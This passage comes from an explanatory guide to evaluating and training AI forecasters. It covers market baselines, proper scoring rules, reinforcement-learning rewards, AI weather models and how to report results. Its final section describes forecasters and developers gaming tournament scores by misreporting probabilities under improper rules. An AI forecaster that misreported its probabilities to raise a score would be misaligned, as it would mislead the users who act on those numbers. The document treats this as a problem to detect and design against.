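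Across 1,367 events, 76% of them in sports, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187. All the models saw the same news and market prices. GPT-5's bets lost money, returning an average of 94 cents per dollar, though this was the best return among the models Yang and colleagues highlight. The "market baseline" returned 90 cents, but this is an odd comparison because it seems to be the return from betting Yes every time. A forecaster who agrees with the price expects the same payout per dollar from both contracts, and the stated rule then buys Yes.

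The betting rule can also hide real information. When the price is 70%, the researcher says either 60% or 40%. Both are below the price, so under the rule the researcher always buys No, makes no use of the source, and only breaks even. After combining the source with the price, the researcher would buy Yes when the combined forecast was 80% and No when it was 60%, for an average return of $1.24 per dollar over all the questions.

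Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show that a forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still profit on average. For example, if an event has a true chance of 60% and the price is 50%, a forecaster who says 90% is less accurate than the price but profits on average by buying Yes. With three or more outcomes, a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can also lose money on average by betting only on the outcome where the forecast differs most from the price.

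Their solution is to make each bet proportional to the disagreement. For a true chance p, a price q and a forecast f, a trader who buys 2(f − q) Yes contracts, or sells them if the number is negative, has an expected profit of

2(f − q)(p − q) = [(q − p)² − (f − p)²] + (f − q)²

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's accuracy advantage over the price, and the last term is the squared disagreement. The squared disagreement can't be negative, so anyone more accurate than the price makes a profit, before fees and as long as their bets don't move the price. A less accurate forecaster can also profit if the average squared disagreement is larger than their accuracy disadvantage. The researcher's accuracy disadvantage is 0.03 and the average squared disagreement is 0.05, so the researcher makes 2 cents per question, whereas the same forecasts earned nothing with $1 bets.

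A trading result depends on both the forecasts and the trading rule. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) separates their effects by running the same archived forecasts through different trading rules. To compare forecasters, an evaluator can instead apply one trading rule to all of their forecasts.

Real trading adds fees, gaps between buying and selling prices, and a limited number of contracts on offer. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave AI models real money to trade with. According to Murphy, most lost money, with losses of 16% to 31% on Kalshi. Gu and colleagues report encouraging returns from live trading with proportional bets, but their test lasted only a month.

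Profits also depend on how closely other traders are watching the market. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) simulated trading on the forecasts of poll-based election models. None would have profited against Kalshi in the presidential contests, which drew more than $200 million. The only clear profit came in House districts, where the contracts were six days old and little money had changed hands. Trading on Polymarket's prices instead would have made 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential contest, but a single election is little evidence of skill.

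### Why the results disagree

| Source | What it tested | Result against the price |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* | Models answering a prompt, added to the price | Gain of about 0.001 nats |
| Dominus | 527 ForecastBench entries on their own | 442 worse, none demonstrably better |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5, given news and prices | Brier score 0.184 against 0.187 |
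| Alur and colleagues | A research system averaged with the price | Brier score 0.106 against 0.111 |
| Murphy | A research system given the price | Index 85.2 against 81.5 |

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate systems that do their own research from models that mostly rely on what they already know. A newer paper, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), supports this. It tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 54 questions with a Polymarket price that the models could not see. Without search, all eight scored 1.8 to 10.8 index points below the market. With search, six of them scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 above it.

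With only 54 questions, those leads could easily be luck. Matching the price also doesn't show that a system would improve it, because that depends on whether their errors differ. In one case, every published forecast overestimated a film's opening weekend, and the models found those forecasts in their searches and repeated the error.

How well an AI forecaster does against a market also depends on when it forecasts. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) asked ten models about 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life. Just after opening, the squared error of the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 17% lower than the market's. Near the close, it was 83% higher. The model's error was 30% lower than the market's when the price was between 40% and 60%, but 69% higher when the price was below 10% or above 90%. The study gives no confidence intervals, but Yang and colleagues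 also found that models did best against the market long before an event and fell behind as it approached.

The benefit also depends on the tools a user already has. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) used two statistical models to predict company earnings, then added the latest share price, market value and monthly return to each model's inputs. The simpler model's forecasts improved about 4.2 times as much as the richer model's. Similarly, an AI advisor that greatly helps a small charity may add almost nothing for a bank with its own analysts.

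### Choosing a baseline where there is no market

Most decisions, such as whether to close a particular road, have no market price to use as a baseline. The baseline should then be the best forecast the user could get without the advisor. Candidates include the base rate for similar cases, a no-change forecast, a simple statistical model, an official forecast and the user's own judgment, recorded before seeing the advisor's. If the advisor costs more than a general chatbot, the chatbot's forecast is also a candidate, because anyone can now ask for one.

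The base rate should match the type of question. Murphy used a separate one for each kind of ForecastBench dataset question. The rates ranged from zero for a tenfold spike in conflict events to 99% for a question type about swimming world records, with 23% for any increase in conflict events. Submitting these rates as forecasts, without any AI, gave an index of 58.3, compared with 62.4 for BLF. A single base rate for all dataset questions would have made BLF's advantage look larger. Murphy calculated the rates from all available ForecastBench questions, including later ones, but an evaluator should use only outcomes known before the forecast.

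The evaluator should choose the baseline on earlier data, because picking the best of many after the results are in would understate the advisor's value, and picking a weak one would overstate it. With enough outcomes, the evaluator can fit a model that combines all the free sources and measure what the advisor's forecast adds to it. Finally, the evaluator should compare a user's expense when following the baseline with the same user's expense when also using the advisor, at that user's own threshold.

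### Prices at turning points

An actively traded price is a strong baseline, but it may be poor at warning of rare changes, partly because correcting a small error can be unprofitable. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens a year from now costs 5 cents, though the true chance is 2%. A trader who bets against the event ties up 95 cents to gain 3 cents on average, a return of about 3%. If a savings account pays more, the price may stay at 5 cents, and a user who acts when the price implies a chance above 3% will act unnecessarily.

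A price can also be too low because few traders have investigated the danger. In a thinly traded market, someone who does the research can bet only small amounts before moving the price, so the research may not pay for itself. If all the traders rely on the same mistaken reports, as the forecasters of the film's opening did, heavy trading won't correct the price. In either case, an advisor that copies the price will repeat the error.

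However, markets can forecast well when conditions are changing. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) found that Kalshi prices beat public weather forecasts in nearly every city. The advantage was largest in Philadelphia, Chicago and New York in winter, when forecasters have to time the arrival of cold fronts. Traders on those markets get a new question and result every day, which gives them far more practice than they get with wars or financial crises.

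There is little evidence that AI forecasters predict rare changes earlier than market prices do. In TimeSeek, all ten models did much worse than the price when traders were nearly certain, which is when a surprise would matter most. But that comparison used the Brier score, which gives little credit for raising a 2% risk to 10%. A better test would include every market priced below 10% on a date fixed in advance, even those where the event never happened. The evaluator could then measure whether adding the AI's forecast to the price reduces losses for users who act on low probabilities. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, so much of the data for this test already exists.

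## Training a forecaster without teaching it to ignore change

Developers can train a language model to forecast by rewarding it for good scores on questions that have already resolved. If the reward is a proper score, the best strategy is to give honest probabilities for rare and common events alike. But rare events provide a weak and noisy training signal, so a model can improve its average score without getting better at anticipating them.

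### How the training works

Several recent experiments use versions of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each resolved question, the training program:

1. Gives the model the question and only the evidence available on the forecast date.
2. Samples several answers, each with its own reasoning and probability. The answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
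3. Scores each probability against the known outcome.
4. Subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. The difference is the answer's advantage.
5. Adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose half of the sampled answers give an event a 2% chance and half give it 10%. The reward is the negative of the Brier score, so higher is better.

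| Outcome | Reward for 2% | Reward for 10% | Advantage of the 10% answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | −0.9604 | −0.8100 | +0.0752 |
| It does not happen | −0.0004 | −0.0100 | −0.0048 |

If the true chance is 10%, training pushes the model toward the wrong answer nine times out of ten. The push toward the right answer is about 16 times as strong when it comes, so the average push is still in the right direction:

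0.1 × 0.0752 − 0.9 × 0.0048 = 0.0032

However, luck typically moves the push on a single question by 0.024, more than seven times the average push. A trainer would need about 225 similar questions before the average push was twice its standard error. For a choice between 40% and 60% when the truth is 60%, the average push is 0.02, six times as strong, and about 96 questions would be enough. Rare-event questions therefore have little influence on a model trained on a mixture of questions.

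The log score helps somewhat. It penalizes the two errors about equally, but the trainer would still need about 145 questions to teach the model to choose 10% over 2%.

If every sampled answer is 2%, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even if the event happens. The method can reinforce a warning only if the model sometimes gives one.

Rewarding a forecaster based on a single outcome can also reinforce a warning given for bad reasons. If a coup happens, training reinforces every answer that gave it an above-average probability, including one that misread a news article. Xu and colleagues warn that this can encourage reasoning that merely rationalizes the outcome.

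### A training step that pushes forecasts toward the status quo

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, the 10% answers would then have an advantage of +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. If the true chance is 10%, their average advantage would be −0.8, so training would push the model toward 2% even though 10% is correct.

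Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the general effect for large groups. For a yes-or-no event with true probability p, the model trains as if the probability were

(p / s₁) / (p / s₁ + (1 − p) / s₀)

Here s₁ is the standard deviation of the sampled answers' scores if the event happens, and s₀ is the standard deviation if it does not. In the example they are 0.0752 and 0.0048, so a true chance of 10% becomes a training target of 0.7%.

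Ye and colleagues trained the language model GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division. The division significantly worsened both the Brier score and the log score, mostly by making the forecasts too extreme. It hardly changed how often the model's top-ranked outcome was correct, so a developer who tracked only that figure would have missed the problem.

This may also explain some earlier failures. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models on resolved questions and found that they came to answer 50% to every question. Levy blamed the noise in single outcomes, but added in October 2026 that the division used in training had weakened these results.

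### Five proper scores as rewards

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of proper score matters. They trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions and tested it on 965 others. The questions covered events in politics, economics, business, science and sports 7 to 90 days ahead. About 27% of the training questions resolved yes.

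The model received summaries of earlier news articles and did not search for its own. Each training run had 200 steps, with eight answers per question and no division by the standard deviation. The five runs differed only in their reward, which was the log, Brier or spherical score or one of two beta scores. The spherical score is the probability given to the actual outcome, divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast. The beta scores were Beta(2, 8), which represents users with an average threshold of 20%, and Beta(8, 8), for users with thresholds near 50%.

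| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Discrimination (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8, 8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies across ten probability ranges. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, so 0.5 means the forecasts are no better than chance at telling the two apart. All five trained models had significantly better Brier scores than the untrained one.

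Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide each improvement into parts due to bias, noise and information. Bias is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes, and information is variation that is related to them. The figures are percentages of the untrained model's estimated Brier score, and a negative figure means training made that part worse.

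| Reward | Gain from less bias | Gain from less noise | Gain from more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8, 8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

Under every reward, more than half of the estimated improvement came from less bias. The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained model. When 73% of questions resolve no, lowering forecasts that are generally too high improves the average score but does not help a user identify the questions that will resolve yes. Turtel and colleagues did not report results for turning points or test whether the forecasts led to better decisions, so it is unclear whether training made the model better or worse at warning of change.

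Turtel and colleagues compared their trained models only with the untrained one, so a simpler method might have achieved part of the gain. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing this kind of training with a separate calibration step that uses the same data and computing power. Calibration alone could not explain the whole improvement, though, because discrimination also improved slightly.

Most of the comparisons between rewards rest on one training run per reward. The team repeated only the log and Brier conditions, with three runs of each. On average, the log reward produced the better Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and discrimination was identical, so the Brier reward's small lead in the first table was probably luck. The kind of error still differed, with the Brier reward producing more information and the log reward producing less bias and noise.

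A user who acts on a single answer has more reason to want low noise than one who can average several answers, because averaging removes some of the noise. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

### Giving more weight to low thresholds

A trainer whose users act on small risks could use a beta reward that emphasizes low thresholds. Beta(2, 8) is a first test of this idea, and the results are not encouraging. When Turtel and colleagues graded all the models with the Beta(2, 8) score, the model trained on it had an average loss of 0.1003, slightly worse than 0.0993 for the log-trained model and 0.0996 for the Brier-trained model. These gaps are too small to rank the three models, and the Beta(2, 8) model came first when the team graded only one answer per question.

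Emphasizing the wrong thresholds may do more harm. The model trained on Beta(8, 8) had a loss of 0.1093 on the Beta(2, 8) score, worse than the untrained model's 0.1067. It had improved on average but apparently become less useful to people with low thresholds.

Beta(2, 8) is still a mild test because most of the users in Richardson's list act at thresholds below 12.5%, and it puts less than a third of its weight there. A reward concentrated at lower thresholds might help more, but it would depend on fewer events. A model rewarded at a single threshold could not learn to distinguish between forecasts on the same side of it unless the trainer mixed in some of the log score.

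### Adding rare events and correcting the probabilities

Another option is to train the model on more questions about rare events. The safest way is to add whole classes of questions, such as every coup question with a base rate below 5%, including those that resolved no. This raises the share of rare-event questions without changing how often they resolve yes.

If there are still too few events, the trainer can keep all of them and discard some of the questions that resolved no. The model will then learn probabilities that are too high. To correct them, convert the forecast to odds, p/(1 − p), and use

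corrected odds = model's odds × (real base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

Suppose the real base rate is 2% and the trainer discards quiet cases until events make up half of the training set. The real odds are 2/98 and the training odds are 1, so the correction divides the model's odds by 49. A 60% forecast has odds of 1.5, which become 0.031, or a probability of 3%. A 90% forecast becomes 16%. A user with a 10% threshold should therefore ignore the first warning and act on the second.

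To see why this works, suppose 3 of 101 similar cases were events, or about 3%. Keeping all the events and one in 49 of the other cases leaves 3 events and 2 others, so events make up 60% of the remaining cases.

The formula assumes that the trainer selected cases only by their outcome. If the trainer added famous crises with unusually clear warning signs, the model would learn to rely on such signs, and adjusting the odds would not fix that. A language model also starts with its own estimates. If a short training run moves them only part of the way toward the artificial base rate, the full correction will make the forecasts too low. The trainer should check the corrected probabilities on questions with the natural mix of outcomes.

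There seems to be no published test of this correction on a language-model forecaster, but weather research shows why some correction is necessary. In *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024) trained models for 124 British weather stations and gave more weight to days when strong winds occurred. On the windiest test days, the models' CRPS was 26% better than with ordinary training. But over all days, the Brier score for whether strong winds would occur was 18% worse, because the models predicted them too often. Training the models on extra examples of extreme winds had a similar effect.

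A trainer can also use each event more than once. Ye and colleagues trained their model to forecast the same events on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks. This improved the Brier score to 0.626, from 0.668 with one date per event. (These scores are higher than the earlier ones because they sum the squared errors over all of a question's possible answers.) The gain was 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days ahead and 0.017 for those made in the last three days, so the method helped most when users would have the most lead time. But the extra dates add no new events, so a model could still learn the peculiarities of a few events.

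### Rewarding added information

Rewarding a model for beating the market price, by subtracting the price's score from the model's, favors the same answers as rewarding the model's score alone, because the price's score is the same for every answer to a question. The subtraction doesn't change a ranking either.

The trainer could instead score a combination of the model's forecast and the market price, such as their simple average. Suppose the price is 70%, and the price and the model's evidence together imply 80%. The model then does best by answering 90%, because the average of 70% and 90% is 80%. Such a model may learn to contribute information the market lacks, but its answers are no longer the probabilities it estimates, so users would have to read the combined figure.

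Ye and colleagues compared their model with market prices but did not reward it for adding information to those prices. Its average log score was 0.73 nats worse than the market's before training and 0.40 nats worse afterwards. This comparison does not show whether the trained model had information that traders lacked.

Training on market prices gives a steadier signal but has the opposite aim. Levy trained small Qwen models to match the prices of the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions. Even the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended up closer to the prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training. Such training might help with questions that have no market, but a model that matched prices perfectly would only reproduce them, including their errors.

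### Training in simulated worlds

In a simulated world, the trainer can measure an event's probability by replaying the simulation. If the event happens in 10% of replays, the trainer can set the reward to −(f − 0.10)², where f is the forecast. A forecast of 10% then always earns 0, and a forecast of 2% always earns −0.0064. On average, this reward favors the right answer as strongly as before, but with almost no random variation.

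Levy tested how much this helps, using school math problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of the training rewarded a small model for getting close to the right answer. The other treated the right answer as a probability, drew a random yes or no from it, and rewarded the model based only on that result. After 512 examples, the first version gave the exact answer about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A model rewarded only for using the right format reached about 67.5%, so the second version had learned nothing useful from the random outcomes. The experiment used the division by the standard deviation, so it probably understates how well training on random outcomes can work.

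The result supports training on known probabilities, but it doesn't show whether skill learned in a simulation transfers to real events. A model could learn the rules of a game, or how often disasters happen in it, and then apply them where they are wrong. This risk is smaller when the simulator is based on well-tested science, as weather simulators are and political ones are not. In a press release about AI weather forecasting, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) lists simulated extreme events among the ways to improve the models' training data.

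### What happened with AI weather models

AI weather models are the best-documented case of training that smooths out extremes. Many are trained to produce a single forecast that minimizes average squared error. Suppose tomorrow's high has a 90% chance of being 30°C and a 10% chance of being 40°C. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the mean, 31°C. If the local record is 38°C, the model will not predict a record, even though there is a 10% chance of one.

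The smoothing affects systems that give one number for a quantity, such as a growth rate or a death toll. It does not affect yes-or-no probabilities, because the mean of an outcome coded as 1 or 0 is its probability.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three leading AI models on about 249,000 local records for heat, cold and wind in 2020. Over all days, the AI models usually had smaller errors than HRES, a leading physics-based model, but HRES did better on the records at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their size, and their errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have difficulty predicting conditions beyond those in their training data.

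Smoothing could produce much the same pattern, and the forecaster's dilemma affects any comparison limited to observed records. Biegert and colleagues, whose team includes Zhang, counted false alarms as well. Their results for heat records in 2022 were:

| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that did not occur | Records predicted for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
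| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed fewer records partly because it predicted so many. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used the actual outcomes to convert each model's forecasts into calibrated probabilities. After this conversion, the AI models' forecasts were more informative about records than the physics-based ones. Training had muted the extremes in the AI forecasts without removing the underlying information.

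Models trained to give a range of possible outcomes do much better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2 is trained on the CRPS, while WeatherGen generates many possible weather patterns from random noise. The table covers record heat over land in 2022, and its last two columns are for forecasts three days ahead.

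| Forecasts | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for each one expected | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 | (baseline) |
| Same ensemble, statistically corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The statistical correction reduced missed records as much as the AI models did, but the probabilities it gave for records were too high. The AI models' probabilities were close to the observed frequencies.

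The training goal may not explain all of the improvement, because these models also differ from the earlier ones in design. The ranking also depends on which data count as the truth. The two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records, but only 317,000 appear in both. The physics-based ensemble predicted records better than the AI models did at some lead times when one of these reconstructions was the reference. The AI models were again better, by 7% to 19%, when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The study covers one year and only temperature, which varies more smoothly than wind or rain.

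Researchers have also tried giving the extremes more weight with a proper score, the threshold-weighted CRPS. In the British wind study, this improved forecasts of strong winds but worsened those of ordinary winds. Mixing the weighted score with the ordinary CRPS reduced this decline.

*Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* found the same trade-off in simple linear models for 47 Dutch stations. Training only on levels above 12 m/s improved the Brier score by up to about 20% for winds above 15 m/s, but made it as much as 50% worse for weaker winds. Neural networks trained with a weighting that still gave ordinary winds considerable weight improved above 12 m/s and did not get noticeably worse below it.

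The best weighting for the neural networks did almost nothing for the linear models, so a trainer can't assume that a weighting from one system will work in another. Results varied so much between training runs that the researchers averaged ten networks before comparing methods. Turtel and colleagues tested most of their language-model rewards in only one run, on far fewer examples than the 23,513 wind readings in the Dutch training data.

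## Reporting results and checking an advisor in use

An advisor's users mostly see the results that someone chose to publish. A one-page report can give them far more information than a leaderboard rank, as long as its writers decide what to include before the test begins.

### A one-page report

Suppose the engineer's county has 20 riverside roads and tests an AI advisor on all of them for 500 nights. As before, a closure costs $2,000, a flood on an open road costs $20,000, and the threshold is 10%. The county's ambulance service uses the same forecasts but avoids any road with more than a 1% chance of flooding, because a stranded ambulance could cost a life. The baseline is the free public river forecast, used at the same thresholds. The report on this fictional advisor might look like this:

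| Item | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions, fixed before the test | Close a road above 10%, reroute ambulances above 1% | |
| Main result, named before the test | Saving at the 10% threshold | |
| Cases | 10,000 road-nights with 100 floods, from 25 storms | |
| Saving over the public forecast | $300,000 | −$40,000 to $640,000 |
| Relative economic value at 1% | 0.78 (public forecast 0.80) | Difference: −0.12 to 0.08 |
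| Value at 5% | 0.60 (public forecast 0.45) | Difference: 0.01 to 0.28 |
| Value at 10% | 0.44 (public forecast 0.28) | Difference: −0.02 to 0.36 |
| Value at 30% | 0.14 (public forecast 0.09) | Difference: −0.14 to 0.25 |
| Calibration, forecasts below 1% | Average forecast 0.03%, floods on 0.17% of road-nights | 0.05% to 0.29% |
| Calibration, forecasts of 1–10% | Average forecast 3.6%, floods on 3.5% of road-nights | 0.9% to 6.1% |
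| Warnings at the 10% threshold | 70 hits, 30 misses, 230 false alarms | Share of floods caught: 56% to 84% |
| Lead time | Median of 7 hours, for the 70 hits only | 6 to 8 hours |
| Forecasts on condition that the reservoir upstream releases water | Average forecast 30%, floods on 20% of 60 road-nights | None given, since there were only three releases |
| Brier score | 0.0079 (public forecast 0.0085) | Difference: −0.0014 to 0.0002 |

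The saving of $300,000 is the difference between two total expenses. With the public forecast, the county would close roads 250 times and catch 50 floods, at a total expense of $1.5 million. With the advisor, it would close roads 300 times and catch 70 floods, at a total expense of $1.2 million.

The comparison depends on only 24 of the hundred floods, the ones that only the advisor or only the public forecast caught. The advisor caught 22 of these and the public forecast caught two. If the 24 floods were independent, the interval would run from about $110,000 to $490,000. But they came from only eight storms, and treating each storm as one event widens the interval until it includes zero. The advisor is promising, but the county has good reason to keep testing it.

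The ambulance service has no reason to switch from the public forecast to the advisor. Sixteen floods occurred on road-nights when the advisor put the chance of flooding below 1%, about five times as many as it forecast. The public forecast gave a chance below 1% for only six floods, but it did so by flagging more than twice as many road-nights.

### Why one combined number would not do

A single score would make advisors easier to rank, but it would hide the ambulance service's problem. The advisor has the better Brier score and the better average over the four values in the report, 0.49 against 0.40, so ranking by either number would lead the ambulance service to choose it.

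In any weighted total, a good result in one row can make up for a bad one in another, so different weights would only change which weakness is hidden. Average accuracy hides missed turning points in the same way. A developer who is paid for the total will also improve whichever row is easiest to improve. One number is enough only when there is one user with one decision, as with the engineer, for whom that number is the saving.

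Reporting many figures lets developers advertise the most flattering one. If a report makes ten independent comparisons, and each has a 5% chance of favoring a worthless advisor by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. In the county's report, a salesperson would quote the value at the 5% threshold, because it is the only one whose interval lies wholly above the public forecast's, even though nobody in the county has that threshold.

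The report names its main result in advance. The other rows help explain that result and show who else might benefit, but none of them can replace it. The authors should publish every row they promised, including the disappointing ones, and someone other than the developer should calculate them. Advertisers can still quote a single row, so a buyer should ask for the whole page.

### How people respond to false alarms

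The $300,000 saving assumes that the engineer acts on every warning. The engineer may not keep doing so, because 230 of the 300 warnings are false alarms. If the engineer ignored half of the warnings at random, the county would pay $1.6 million, more than if it always followed the public forecast. The advisor is a better choice than the public forecast only if the engineer follows more than about 63% of its warnings.

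Researchers call the loss of trust after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. They have studied it mostly with weather warnings, and none of the studies below tested AI advisors.

Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment in LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights, and the analysis covered 354 students. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the best threshold for salting was a 20% chance of a freeze. A computer advised students when to salt, using different thresholds for different groups. About half of the advised students also saw the probability of a freeze.

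| Computer's threshold | False alarms, as a share of advice to salt | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to the students' trust, their decisions or how closely they followed the advice. Adding the probability to the advice at the 20% threshold improved their decisions by $59 a night and led them to follow the advice more closely, but they still fell well short of the $920 they could have achieved by always following it. False alarm rates differed by only 15 percentage points across the range tested, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if an advisor's false alarm rate fell from 70% to 10%.

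Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a larger benefit from probabilities. In their main study, 240 students each made 100 choices between paying a fixed cost and risking a loss. When the best choice differed from the sensible choice without a forecast, students who saw only a recommendation made the best choice 62% or 68% of the time, depending on the cost, while those who saw only the probability did so 88% or 94% of the time. False alarms made students less willing to depart from their usual choice in every format, but the effect was larger when they saw a recommendation alone.

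Recommendations worked better than probabilities when the usual choice was right, and giving students both captured most of the benefit of each. A follow-up study found little evidence that explaining how the computer reached its recommendation could replace the probability. However, the loss occurred in about half of all rounds, so the students were not dealing with rare events.

An online experiment in the UK separated the effects of false alarms and misses. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, asked people how much they would pay for protection in each of ten seasons. People who had received many false alarms paid less after a warning, while those who had experienced many misses paid more whether or not there was a warning. Both effects were small compared with the effect of the stated probability.

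Evidence from real tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms in the United States, is more mixed:

- **Deaths and injuries:** Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm ratio went with 12–29% more deaths.
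- **Interviews after storms:** Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by phone soon after 17 weather events. For every ten percentage points that a county's false alarm ratio was higher, the odds that someone took protective action were about 18% lower.
- **Surveys:** Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's false alarm ratio and whether people said they had acted.

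These studies compare places that may differ in other ways, such as how people there learn about storms. Only 11% of the people Trainor and colleagues sampled took part, and Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories. It is also unclear how the ratio could affect behavior, because people hardly seem to notice it. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated it at 39% on average, when the true average for their counties was about 87%. Trainor and colleagues found no link between the official ratio and the one people perceived after adjusting for other factors.

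A warning system that malfunctions may do more damage. In Carnation, Washington, a dam siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. In *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor told Nautilus about driving to the evacuation site each time and finding that nobody else was coming. LeClerc cites research suggesting that people tolerate false alarms better when they can see the cause. An advisor's operator could therefore follow each false alarm with a short explanation, such as "the storm turned north after midnight".

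The cry-wolf effect is probably real but seems too small to justify raising a threshold that suits the user's costs. If the county raised its threshold to 30%, false alarms would fall from 230 to 60, but misses would rise from 30 to 60. This would cost $1.4 million even if the engineer followed every warning. The change would be worthwhile only if the engineer would otherwise ignore more than a quarter of the warnings.

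Stating the probability is a better first step, but it can backfire when the probability is low. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, people who saw a freeze probability of around 20% salted less often than people who saw only a temperature forecast, even though salting was worthwhile. *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (2024) found that when the warned area included places with only a 10% chance of a tornado, people who saw probabilities made fewer correct decisions at low probabilities and more at high ones, with no overall gain. When the warned area stopped at about 30%, seeing probabilities improved decisions overall. An advisor for users with low thresholds should therefore state both the probability and the recommended action, for example "12% chance of flooding, above your 10% threshold: close the road".

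### Gaming the results

Developers and forecasters respond to incentives too, and they can raise a published score without giving better advice.

A contest that pays only the leaders rewards forecasters for standing out. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) simulated a five-question tournament between 30 ordinary forecasters and one who knew the true probabilities. When that forecaster answered honestly, they finished in the top three only 13.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% by pure luck. Misreporting two answers could raise this to 17.3%, though that figure is probably a little too high because it is the best result from many distortions the researchers tried. The advantage of misreporting any one answer shrank a lot after about ten questions. An organizer can therefore ask many unrelated questions, or pay everyone according to a proper score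 instead of by rank.

A scoring rule is improper if it can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe, and even a well-known platform can adopt one by accident. Good Judgment Open, the public forecasting site of the company Good Judgment, averaged Brier scores over the days a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and the question otherwise stays open for a year. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that the best opening forecast under this rule is 74%. This happens because questions can close early, and the remedy is the one given earlier for daily forecasts. An evaluator can test any new rule by simulating a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and checking whether reporting different ones ever improves the expected score.

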